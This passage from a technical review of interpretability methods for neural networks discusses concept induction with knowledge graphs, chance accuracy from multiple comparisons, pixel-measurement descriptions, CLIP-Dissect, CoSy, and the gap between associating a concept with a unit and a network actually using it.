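These figures describe the same painters that the trees learned from. D'Aquin and Klochko mention no separate test set, and the accuracy of 92.5% also suggests there was none, because it requires at least 40 examples (37 correct out of 40). The figures therefore don't show whether "socialist realism" would predict the unit's activation for other painters. The test also excludes nearly all painters, because they fall between the two extremes.

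### A model of materials

The larger experiment used MEGNet, a network that predicts a material's formation energy, the change in energy when the material forms from its elements. Its input is a graph of atoms and their interactions, which is separate from the knowledge graph. D'Aquin and Klochko linked each of the nearly 70,000 materials to facts about its size, formula and elements using its identifier in a public database.

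They compared three kinds of unit. The baseline was the network's raw units. They also trained sparse autoencoders with three times as many features as each layer had units. The remaining kind came from self-organizing maps, small grids of units that each represent a typical pattern of activations. For each input, the training procedure finds the map unit whose weights are most similar to the layer's activations $x$, and moves it and its neighbours slightly closer:

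$$w_i' = w_i + \theta_i\,\alpha\,(x - w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weights of unit $i$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which started at 0.005. The factor $\theta_i$ is 1 for the unit most similar to the input and smaller for units farther from it on the grid. At first, the most similar unit therefore moves 0.5% of the way towards the input. Similar inputs eventually gather in the same area of the map, as d'Aquin explained in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (2023). The maps for MEGNet had 25 units each.

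The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 best trees for each layer and method. These trees have a depth of 1, so each uses a single condition.

| Layer, earliest first | Raw units | Self-organizing map | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0, activation | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| Block 1, node function | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| Block 1, state function | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
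| Block 2, node function | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.796 |
| Block 2, state function | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| Output, layer 0 | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| Output, layer 2 | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.788 |

Raw units did worst in every layer, and the maps did best in all but the last. D'Aquin and Klochko conclude that both extraction methods find features that tend to be interpretable, and that even the raw units are more interpretable than random. They add that the autoencoders were harder to train well, so they might improve with better settings.

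### How well random properties would do

Random properties would score well above 50% in this test, because the tree can choose the best of many. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, traced several common failures of learning programs to this kind of choice. A program that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates will overfit and select the wrong attributes unless it adjusts for how many it scored.

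Suppose a graph offers $m$ yes-or-no properties that have nothing to do with the unit, and each is true of any given input with probability ½, independently of the others. The number of inputs that one property sorts correctly, $X$, then has a binomial distribution with 40 trials. A tree can also use the property in reverse, so it gets the larger of $X$ and $40 - X$ right. The chance that the best property sorts at least $k$ inputs correctly is

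$$P(\text{best} \ge k) = 1 - (1 - q_k)^m \qquad\text{where}\qquad q_k = P(\max(X,\, 40 - X) \ge k)$$

For $k = 30$, or 75% accuracy, $q_k$ is about 0.0022, so only one property in 450 does that well. But with 300 properties to choose from, the chance that at least one does is 49%. The average accuracy of the best property rises with the number available:

| Random properties | Average accuracy of the best one |
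|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 300 | 74% |
| 500 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 77% |

With several hundred properties, then, a meaningless unit would reach about 75% accuracy by chance. Properties in a real graph overlap, which lowers this figure by leaving fewer independent chances of a match. Rare properties also contribute less, since one that is true of only four of the 40 inputs can give at most 60% accuracy. Numerical properties raise the figure because the tree can also choose the threshold. If their values were random, 50 of them would be enough to reach 74%, and the materials graph consists largely of numbers.

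In four of the seven layers, the raw units averaged 74.3% or 74.4%, so they may be no more related to the graph than random units.

Averaging only the 16 best trees raises the scores further. With 300 random yes-or-no properties and independent units, the 16 best of 25 units would average about 75%, the 16 best of 48 about 77%, and the 16 best of 192 nearly 80%. This favours the autoencoders because they have more features to select from. The smallest layer has 16 raw units, so all of them count, but its autoencoder has 48 features. A layer of 64 units would have an autoencoder with 192. Selection alone could account for two or three points of the autoencoders' 3.6-point average lead over the raw units.

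The maps' results are harder to dismiss because, with 25 units per layer, the maps gain little from selection, yet they averaged 85% to 87% in five layers. But a map unit represents a cluster of similar inputs, and materials that resemble each other in one respect usually do in others. A group built around any randomly chosen material might be almost as easy to separate from the rest. Comparing the map units with such groups would show whether the units themselves explain the high averages.

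The trees for the painters had three levels, which makes chance success even more likely. Suppose one condition sorts 30 of the 40 painters correctly and leaves two groups of 20, each with five exceptions. With 300 random properties, there is a 67% chance that at least one puts all of a given group's five exceptions on the same side, with no more than four of its other 15 painters. There is then at least a 69% chance that another property perfectly separates the exceptions from those other painters. A tree could thus exceed 90% accuracy without describing the unit. The real risk is probably lower, because properties such as belonging to a particular movement apply to few painters.

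Better tests would be easy to run. With nearly 70,000 materials, a researcher could check each tree on inputs not used to train it, including ordinary ones between the extremes. Shuffling the "high" and "low" labels and training new trees would show how accurate a tree could be by chance with the actual properties. Jensen and Cohen discuss both kinds of test, along with the Bonferroni adjustment, which makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows. With 300 of the yes-or-no properties above, a single condition would have to sort at least 33 of the 40 inputs correctly, or 82.5%, to meet the adjusted threshold.

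### Facts that stand in for other facts

Even if a condition holds on new inputs, it may be a proxy for what the unit responds to. Some conditions for MEGNet make scientific sense. Trees for the raw units and autoencoder features often used electron affinity, the energy change when an isolated atom gains an electron. D'Aquin and Klochko note that electron affinity is intuitively related to formation energy. Trees for the map units often used the number of different elements in the material.

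Other conditions make much less sense as definitions. For the raw units in several layers, one of the three most frequent properties was the abundance of a material's elements in the Earth's crust. MEGNet receives a material's structure, with no information about the Earth's crust. But oxygen is the crust's most abundant element, so if the materials with the highest activations all contained oxygen, crust abundance would separate them well. Any other number that the graph records for oxygen might too, and small differences among the 40 examples would determine which one the tree used. In one layer, the autoencoder's most frequent properties even included the uncertainty in an element's atomic weight.

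Linking by identifier always carries this risk because it brings in every fact in the entry. The researcher still has to decide which of several correlated facts is the most plausible explanation, or find inputs for which those facts differ. For crust abundance, this could mean comparing materials that contain oxygen with materials made of other abundant elements, such as silicon and aluminium.

Biology has much larger databases of this kind. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Genes have standard identifiers, so researchers can look up their functions and interactions without labelling any cells. The study extracted over 107,000 autoencoder features across 30 layers. Depending on the model and layer, 29% to 59% of them matched entries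 in at least one of five databases covering gene functions, biological pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation.

The study found that the models contained organised knowledge of pathways and interactions, but very little about how some genes regulate others. Genes that are active together may belong to the same pathway without one controlling the other, so a feature's match with a pathway does not show that the model has learned how the pathway works.

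### Measuring the pixels instead

In their agricultural study, Dalal and colleagues had no graph entries to look up, so they calculated facts from the pixels. They wanted to know what neurons respond to in image backgrounds, since classifiers often rely on them. They cite an experiment in which a model trained on only eight background pixels from each leaf photograph identified the correct class 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

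Dalal and colleagues used patches of 20 × 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre of each image, enlarged to the normal input size of four convolutional networks. Most patches showed little or nothing of the plant that the network was supposed to classify. A program called UDAT described each patch with 338 numbers, which belong to 13 families. The families include:

- edge statistics, which measure how sharply brightness changes and in which directions;
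- Gabor filters, which measure how strongly a patch contains stripes of a certain width and direction;
- Tamura features, which approximate the coarseness, contrast and directionality that people see in a texture.

UDAT can produce 4,041 numbers per patch, but most describe a mathematical transformation of the image, such as the Fourier transform of its wavelet transform. Dalal and colleagues left these out because nobody could relate them to anything visible.

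A logical program needs classes rather than measurements, so they divided the range of each number into five equal intervals and made every interval a class in an ontology. One patch, for example, had a value of 0.1225 for a particular Gabor filter, which put it in the class for values from 0.105 to 0.150. A description of such patches has the form

$$\text{Image} \sqcap \exists\,\text{hasGabor}_2.[0.105,\ 0.150]$$

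The symbol $\sqcap$ means "and", and $\exists$ means "there is". The expression covers every image that has a value in this interval for this filter.

This ontology contains much less knowledge than SUMO or even the Wikipedia hierarchy. It records which interval belongs to which measurement, but nothing about how the measurements relate to soil, leaves or one another. A spreadsheet with 338 columns would hold almost the same information. The logical search can combine conditions into a readable rule, but the ontology cannot supply a more general concept the way SUMO supplied "transitway" for roads.

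### From 105,000 cases to 13,164

Dalal and colleagues examined three layers, from the middle to near the end, in each of four networks (ResNet50V2, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16). They reduced each channel to one number by averaging its activations over the patch. They then selected 50 channels per layer, favouring those whose activations varied widely and tracked the network's confidence in its answer.

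They then used concept induction with DL-Learner to describe the patches that activated each channel strongly. The search used 70% of the patches and one family of measurements at a time, and kept only the highest-ranked description. The other 30% served as a test. On these patches, the channel's activations had to be significantly higher where the description held than where it did not, and the difference had to be large enough by a measure called Cliff's delta:

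$$\delta = P(A^+ > A^-) - P(A^+ < A^-)$$

$A^+$ is the activation for a random patch that fits the description, and $A^-$ is the activation for a random patch that does not. The minimum was 0.33, so if there are no ties, a description can pass when the patch that fits has the higher activation in only about two out of three such pairs.

They repeated this for five datasets and five patch positions:

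| Stage | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Channel paired with a family of measurements | 105,000 |
| DL-Learner found a description | 77,027 |
| Description tested on held-out patches | 48,013 |
| Activations significantly higher | 22,332 |
| Difference also large enough | 13,164 |

Dalal and colleagues count the last group as validated. It makes up 27.4% of the pairs they tested and 12.5% of those they started with. Many descriptions dropped out because they were too general, or because fewer than three held-out patches matched them or fewer than three didn't. For Zernike moments, which measure shape, DL-Learner returned 7,759 descriptions, and every one was "Thing", the class that contains everything.

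Dalal and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests. At their significance level of 0.05, about 2,400 of the 48,013 pairs would pass by chance if none of the descriptions were true. More than nine times as many passed, so most of the significant results probably reflect real associations, although the tests are not independent because they reuse the same patches and channels. The held-out patches influenced the interval boundaries, but only through their highest and lowest measurements. The test results are still much stronger evidence than a tree's accuracy on the examples it learned from.

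### Depth and the choice of measurements

The share of tested pairs that passed fell sharply from the middle layers to the deep ones. In the table, the row for all families averages the 25 combinations of dataset and patch position, and the other rows pool them.

| Family of measurements | Middle | Mid-deep | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 40.2% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
| Edge statistics | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
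| Gabor filters | 60.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura features | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier features | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Object statistics | not tested | not tested | 8.5% |

Part of the overall decline comes from testing different families at different depths. Dalal and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet to choose which families to test in each layer. They tested edge statistics and Gabor filters only in the middle layers, where these did very well, and object statistics only in the deep layers, where these did badly. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the success of the edge and Gabor measurements from the effect of depth. The Tamura features allow a fairer comparison because they appear at all three depths. Their rate fell by about 40% from the middle to the deep layers, whereas the overall rate fell by 70%. The rate for Chebyshev–Fourier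 features, which describe patterns by their spatial frequency, fell almost as steeply as the overall rate.

Using a language model here also makes the choice of candidate concepts opaque again. That choice affects which descriptions the search can consider, although every description still has to pass the same test. Trying all the families in all the layers would remove the problem but require more computation.

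A decline with depth fits the Network Dissection results, in which later layers detected fewer textures and more objects. A low rate in the deep layers may therefore mean only that their channels respond to things that texture measurements cannot describe.

### Reliance on the background

The patches came from an earlier experiment in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, where Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much networks rely on the background. They trained each network on whole images and tested it on the small patches. If its accuracy was above chance, they took the margin as evidence that it relied on the background.

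A plausible expectation is that networks with a larger margin would have more neurons that respond to measurable properties of background patches. The five datasets in the neuron analysis show no such pattern:

| Dataset | Accuracy on patches | Chance | Margin in points | Validated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50.0% | 20.2 | 22.0% |
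| Cassava | 33.6% | 20.0% | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford 102 Flowers | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 28.0% |

The rank correlation between the margin and the share of validated pairs is −0.1. Dalal and colleagues conclude that reliance on context and the interpretability of neurons are different aspects of a network's behaviour. That may be true, but five datasets are too few to show it, and both columns have problems.

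The margin partly reflects uneven class sizes. WeedCrop has only two classes, and a network that always predicts the more common one can score well. To check for this, Dalal and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of images from each class. On WeedCrop patches, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 fell to an accuracy of almost exactly 50%, with an average precision of about 25%. A network that always predicts the same class produces these figures, because its precision is 50% for that class and counts as zero for the other. The two networks had apparently not learned to distinguish crops from weeds by the background. DenseNet121 and VGG16 stayed above chance on the balanced patches, so their reliance on the background seems real. The evidence for Cassava also depended on the network, while the results for OpenSprayer hardly changed.

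The share of validated pairs also depends on the size of the dataset. With Cassava's 21,397 images, even a small difference in activation is statistically significant, and only 36% of the significant pairs also had a large enough difference. WeedCrop has 2,822 images, and all but one of its 1,642 significant pairs had a large enough difference, because only a large difference reaches significance in small groups. More than half of the usable descriptions for WeedCrop were not tested because there were too few patches on one side of the comparison.

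There is also little reason to expect the two columns to agree. A channel that responds to sharp edges in a patch of soil may respond just as strongly to sharp edges on a leaf. Networks need such channels whether or not they exploit the background, so responding to background patches does not make a channel a background detector. Dalal and colleagues call the validated pairs "context-sensitive", but they did not compare the same channels' responses to patches of the plants themselves. Enlarging the patches also changes the size of their features. A patch 20 pixels wide becomes 224 pixels wide for three of the networks, so a one-pixel leaf vein becomes a band about 11 pixels wide. A channel's response to that band may be a poor guide to its response to the vein in the full photograph.

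### What the new vocabulary can express

Measured properties have advantages over labels. The formulas give the same result for everyone, apply to any collection of images, and do not depend on what an annotator noticed. Because they do not identify objects, they avoid errors such as an annotator missing a man on a forklift.

That is also their main limitation. A farmer may want to know whether a disease classifier relies on the soil, the sky or the hand holding the leaf. Learning that a channel prefers Gabor values between 0.105 and 0.150 does not help. To connect that interval to soil, someone would have to look at patches within it and decide what most of them show, which is the kind of labelling the method avoids. Hitzler's group wanted concepts that people could understand without knowing about deep learning, but only readers who know image processing can understand these descriptions.

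Database fields suit some users much better. Electron affinity is an ordinary concept for a chemist, and so is a metabolic pathway for a biologist. The graph already uses the terms in which such experts want an explanation. But neither approach can identify a lamp in an ordinary photograph.

Measurements could still help check the names that other methods give for photographs. In one replication of the neuron study, "broccoli, cheese" passed as the name of a neuron in a network trained on scenes. That name would be hard to defend if a simple measurement of colour or texture predicted the neuron's activation on new images just as well as the presence of broccoli and cheese did.

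## Vision-language models as another replacement for labels

Formulas can measure the texture of a photograph, but they can't find objects in it, such as lamps. Models trained on images and text often can, so they are the main alternative to knowledge graphs as a source of names for concepts. The best known is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce embeddings of the same length. Training on captioned pictures moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can then compare any picture with any word by taking the dot product of their embeddings.

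### Matching activations with a list of words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses these comparisons to name units. It needs a network, a collection of images and a list of words, normally the 20,000 most common in English. The images need no labels and don't have to be chosen to suit the words.

The method starts by computing a table with a row for every image and a column for every word. If $I_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $T_j$ is the embedding of word $j$, the entry is

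$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

It then records the unit's average activation on each image and names the unit after the word whose column best matches those activations.

Results depend heavily on how the match is scored. Cosine similarity between the column and the activations found the right name for only 15.9% of units in a test where the answers were known. Oikarinen and Weng think it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The score they adopted, SoftWPMI, found 95.0%. It uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. For word $t$ and unit $k$, it is

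$$S(t,k) = \sum_{x} \log\bigl(1 - r_x\,(1 - p(t \mid x))\bigr) - \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$, out of all the words in the list. The weight $r_x$ falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth. The sum is higher for words that fit the unit's images, and the last term lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many units in the layer.

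The weights prevent one odd image from ruling out a good word. The sum is the logarithm of a product with one factor per image. If the hundredth image clearly does not show the concept, its factor is about 0.03. With a weight of 1, the factor would be almost zero, and no other image could make up for it.

The 95.0% comes from the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron corresponds to one ImageNet class and the word list contained exactly those 1,000 class names. Oikarinen and Weng also compared their method with Network Dissection on the final layer of a scene classifier, using the same Broden images and concepts for both. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's labels. CLIP-Dissect named the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

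Final-layer neurons are unusually easy to name because each one is trained to represent a class that already has a name. In a separate evaluation of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% on average.

The method can also identify neurons for concepts that are missing from the probing images. With pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds or dogs, it correctly named 22 of 59 neurons for bird species and 46 of 118 for dog breeds. It identified a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not do this, since the IoU for an absent concept is always zero. But names found this way are extrapolations, and someone still has to test them on images of the concept.

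CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active, which makes simple local patterns harder to name, and it sometimes gives a broader name than the images justify. Oikarinen and Weng also warn that it may fail on subjects that CLIP has learned little about, such as astronomical images.

### Masks without annotators

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin keep the masks of Network Dissection but generate them with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can outline things it wasn't trained to outline. The user supplies lists of concepts, perhaps one of objects and another of colours, and the model assigns each pixel the most likely concept from each list. A concept's mask therefore depends on what else is in its list. If the list includes sofas but not armchairs, the model may well mark an armchair as a sofa.

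La Rosa and Gilpin look for logical combinations of concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog", whose combined mask overlaps most with a unit's activations. With 1,000 concepts, there are billions of combinations of three, so the program keeps only the five most promising at each step. It also divides each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and explains each range separately. A unit that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to grass can then be labelled with both concepts.

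They tested 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using ADE20K images. The table gives the average IoU for masks from human annotators, a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, and the open-vocabulary model. It omits the middle range because the published open-vocabulary figures for that range duplicate those for the range below, probably by mistake.

| Activation range | Human masks | Fixed vocabulary | Open vocabulary |
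|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| Second lowest | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Second highest | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

Replacing the annotators with a vision-language model hardly changed the scores. But each score compares an explanation with the masks used to find it, so similar scores do not mean the units got the same names. If the model consistently marked armchairs as sofas, a unit that responds to armchairs would get a good score but the wrong name. La Rosa and Gilpin analyse the differences between the two sets of explanations in terms of misalignment and granularity, for example whether a mask covers a whole object or one of its parts.

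### Three methods on the same neurons

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with CLIP-Dissect and the 2023 language model GPT-4 on the dense layer of their scene classifier. They tested every name with Google images, as in their main study. Which method did best depends on what one counts:

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed name | 20 | 8 | 27 |
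| Different confirmed names | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons that also passed the Mann-Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different names after that test, as reported | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| Different names after that test, recounted | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| Confirmed neurons that fewer than half of other images activated | 7 | 3 | 15 |

GPT-4 named the most neurons, while concept induction produced the largest number of different names. Dalal and colleagues emphasise this variety and conclude that concept induction outperforms both alternatives.

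Their count after the Mann-Whitney test does not match their tables. For concept induction, the correct count is 18, since two neurons share the name "skyscraper". GPT-4's names failed the test for two neurons, but both names, "living room" and "urban street scene", passed for other neurons, so all 14 names survived. One of the two failures also looks like a misprint, because the table gives a p-value of 0.164 for neuron 31, but its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to 0.0164, which would pass.

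Concept induction's corrected lead over GPT-4, 18 different names to 14, is modest, though some of GPT-4's names are nearly synonymous. Merging "kitchen" with "kitchen scene", "bathroom" with "bathroom interior", and "street scene" with "urban street scene" would leave GPT-4 with 11. But GPT-4 leads clearly if a confirmed neuron must also stay inactive for more than half of the other images. The 15 GPT-4 neurons that pass this test have 12 different names, compared with seven for concept induction. This comparison is approximate because each method's other images came from searches for its own names.

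The methods also had different inputs. Dalal and colleagues gave concept induction and GPT-4 the lists of objects that people had recorded for ADE20K, although GPT-4 received far fewer negative examples. CLIP-Dissect received only the images and the list of common words. Comparing concept induction with GPT-4 is therefore a better test of a graph's value. GPT-4 had the same kind of human labels but no class hierarchy, and it found acceptable names for more neurons than concept induction did.

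Many of those names are not very informative, however. Nine of GPT-4's 14 are scene categories that the network had learned to recognise, such as "bedroom", or slight variations on them, and neurons near the output would be expected to respond to the output categories. For neuron 41, GPT-4 proposed "living room" and concept induction proposed "open fireplace, coffee table". The longer name would tell a researcher more if it were correct, but the study did not test whether the neuron responds to living rooms that have neither object.

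CLIP-Dissect's names probably did about as well as random names would have, so something may have gone wrong in the experiment. For 31 of the 48 neurons in its table, images found under the proposed name activated the neuron less often than other images did. This was true of 11 of 50 neurons for concept induction and 4 of 50 for GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect named neuron 51 "bedroom", but only 4% of bedroom images activated it, compared with 98% of images found under GPT-4's name, "street scene".

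CLIP-Dissect identified 95% of final-layer neurons elsewhere, so it should do better than this on the layer before. Some names may have been attached to the wrong neurons, which could explain the poor result. The table also omits neurons 57 and 60 as inactive, although both were active in the tests of the other methods. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that CLIP-Dissect is worse than concept induction.

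### What the concept vectors add

Dalal and colleagues also ran their probe test on the concepts from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. Average accuracy on new images was as follows:

| Method | Concepts | Linear probe | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 69 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 87.6% | 88.9% |

Concept induction and CLIP-Dissect were practically equal. GPT-4's concepts were somewhat harder to detect, and the worst was "indoor home setting", at 67% for the linear probe. Two of the six pairwise comparisons had p-values below 0.05 (0.031 and 0.049), but neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni adjustment.

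With the linear probe, concept induction's best 22 concepts average 96.0%, which Dalal and colleagues cite as evidence of an advantage. But choosing the best third of any list raises its average, and the best seven of CLIP-Dissect's 22 concepts average 95.6%.

One of CLIP-Dissect's concepts was "Dallas", and the linear probe detected it with 95% accuracy, probably because a scene classifier can tell city views from other pictures, not because it represents Dallas. "Dallas" does not appear in the table of active neurons, so CLIP-Dissect presumably assigned it to a neuron that never activated. The method picks the highest-scoring word even when no word fits, although Oikarinen and Weng discuss how its scores could be used to identify interpretable neurons.

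### Scoring names with generated images

A fairer comparison would test all the methods in the same way. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do this by turning each proposed name into pictures with an image generator. They run 50 generated pictures through the network, along with ordinary control images, and compare the unit's activations. One of their scores is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control image:

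$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

$A_0$ contains the activations for the control images and $A_1$ those for the generated pictures. The term $\mathbf{1}[a < b]$ is 1 if the generated picture has the higher activation and 0 otherwise. A random name should score about 0.5. Kopf and colleagues tested the procedure on output neurons, whose correct names are known. Correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average and random names between 0.44 and 0.49, depending on the network.

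They then tested three methods on 50 units near the end of each of six networks. INVERT chooses names from the concept labels of an annotated image collection. MILAN is a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of what activates units.

| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
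| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

CLIP-Dissect's AUC was about as high as that of INVERT, which needs labelled images and has an advantage on this measure because it chooses the name with the highest AUC on its own labelled images. Kopf and colleagues also measured how far the average activation rose above the average for control images, and CLIP-Dissect came first on that measure for five of the six networks. Labelling the probing images may therefore add little for late layers in networks trained on everyday photographs.

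These scores are far better than those in the 2025 comparison by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, where the best method with single-concept names reached a correlation of only 0.24 on a ResNet-50. But AUC and correlation measure different things. For example, a method might name a unit "little blue heron" when it responds equally to all birds. If 59 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are birds, the generated heron images will activate the unit more than the 94% of control images without birds, and more than about half of the rest. The AUC is then 0.97, even though only one in 59 of the control images that activate the unit shows a little blue heron. Correlation across the whole collection would be much lower because the unit responds to so many other birds.

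A high AUC therefore shows that pictures of the concept activate the unit, but not that the name is specific enough. A stricter test could use control images of similar concepts, such as other herons. Kopf and colleagues also point out that generators have trouble with abstract names. MILAN often produced descriptions like "white areas", so its low scores may partly reflect bad generated images. CoSy also depends partly on image-text models, because Kopf and colleagues used CLIP to decide which generator and prompt produced the most realistic images.

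### Giving an image-text model the graph's vocabulary

Image-text models take little effort to use and cover many everyday concepts, but a user cannot trace why CLIP associates a picture with a word. They also learn from captions, so they still depend on people having described images, though not for the study. A knowledge graph is easier to inspect but needs a link to the images. An obvious option is to combine the two, with the model linking images to nodes and the graph supplying the concepts.

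CLIP-Dissect can already use any list of words, including the names of a graph's classes, but its accuracy depends heavily on the list. Oikarinen and Weng compared the names it proposed for neurons in the final layer of a ResNet-50 with the correct ones, using a text model that scores identical names as 1. The average score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list contained the exact class names. A specialist graph could supply the exact terms for a field whose vocabulary is missing from common English, but it would help only if the image-text model could recognise what the terms refer to, such as different types of galaxy.

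A graph's relations could also help. An open-vocabulary segmentation model could supply the outlines that Massidda and Bacciu combined into masks for broader concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin let users refine an explanation by adding broader or narrower concepts and generating new masks, but users have to think of the concepts themselves. A class hierarchy could suggest them. If a unit is named "dog", the program could then test every breed listed below it.

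Dalal and colleagues describe a related framework by Guan and colleagues (2024), which explains a scene classifier's predictions using each scene's core concepts from ConceptNet. In Dalal and colleagues' own method, an image-text model could replace the human-made object lists. The logical search would remain the same, and a user could still see which images and classes led to a name.

Concept induction needs definite facts, but CLIP provides only degrees of similarity, so someone must choose a threshold. Even with a good detector, most detections of a rare object may still be false, as with the neuron named "buffet". The reasoner would treat every detection as fact and add every broader class that the hierarchy implies.

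Some of these errors would matter little, since a false report that is equally common among positive and negative examples does not favour any name. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the model mistakes postboxes for fire hydrants, for example, a unit that responds to postboxes may get the name "fire hydrant". Researchers could measure the effect of such errors by tagging the same 1,370 ADE20K images with a model and comparing the names with those from the human lists. They would need to test the names on images from another source, because if the same model also chose the test images, it could select postboxes again and the wrong name would pass the test.

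## Whether a match with the graph shows that the network uses the concept

Better detectors would reduce the number of wrong names, but even a correct name leaves a question open. A unit may respond to every bed and to nothing else, while the network ignores that unit when it decides whether a photograph shows a bedroom. Three claims about beds need different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
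|---|---|---|
| Association | The unit's activation is higher when an image shows a bed | Activations for images with and without beds |
| Readability | The layer's activations contain enough information to tell whether there is a bed | A probe's accuracy on new images |
| Use | Changing the unit changes the network's answer in the way "bed" predicts | An intervention, such as ablation |

Nearly all the results for graph-based names concern association or readability. In the agricultural study, networks that relied more on the background did not have more neurons with validated background descriptions, which is one reason not to infer from such results that a network uses a concept.

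*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network fails at ordinary sums without it.

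### A network with two bed units

Consider a made-up network with two units, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Each has the value 1 if the image shows a bed and 0 if it doesn't. The network answers "bedroom" if its score is above zero. The table gives the score for a photograph of a bed in three versions of this network:

| Version | Score | Both on | $u_1$ off | $u_2$ off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit ignored | $2u_1 - 1$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
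| Shared work | $2u_1 + 2u_2 - 1$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Backup | $2\max(u_1, u_2) - 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Both units match "bed" perfectly in every version. Concept induction would give the name a coverage of 1, and a probe could read the concept from either unit without error. But in the version that ignores $u_2$, switching that unit off has no effect. More probing images would not reveal this, because the two units have the same activation on every image.

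Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses. When both units contribute to the score, turning off either one leaves the answer as "bedroom", so a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Measuring the score would reveal the effect, since it falls from 3 to 1. In the backup version, even the score stays the same until both units are off.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in real networks. Some of the many units in a layer are likely to have similar effects on the output, and researchers can often remove parts of a network without much loss of performance. Redundancy can also be lopsided, with one active unit cancelling the effect of another. Ablation then finds the first unit but misses the second unless the researcher has already switched the first off.

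*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports a possible case in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. A probe had picked out five neurons associated with the reliability of the model's answers. Switching off any one of them did not change accuracy, and neither did switching off five random neurons. Switching off all five selected neurons reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points overall and 8.3 points on questions about identifying objects. The test had only 200 questions, so the overall drop amounts to four answers.

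### Pillows, beds and furniture

Even when ablating a unit has an effect, the result may not show which concept the unit represents, because some objects usually occur together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a bed, and pillows appear in 90 of those but only 10 of the others. A perfect pillow detector would be active for 90% of the images with beds and about 1% of the rest, so it could easily be mistaken for a bed detector. If the network used it to recognise bedrooms, switching it off would reduce accuracy on bedrooms, as we would expect if it detected beds.

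Freiesleben describes the same problem for concept activation vectors. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the examples, the "basketball" vector may represent the colour orange.

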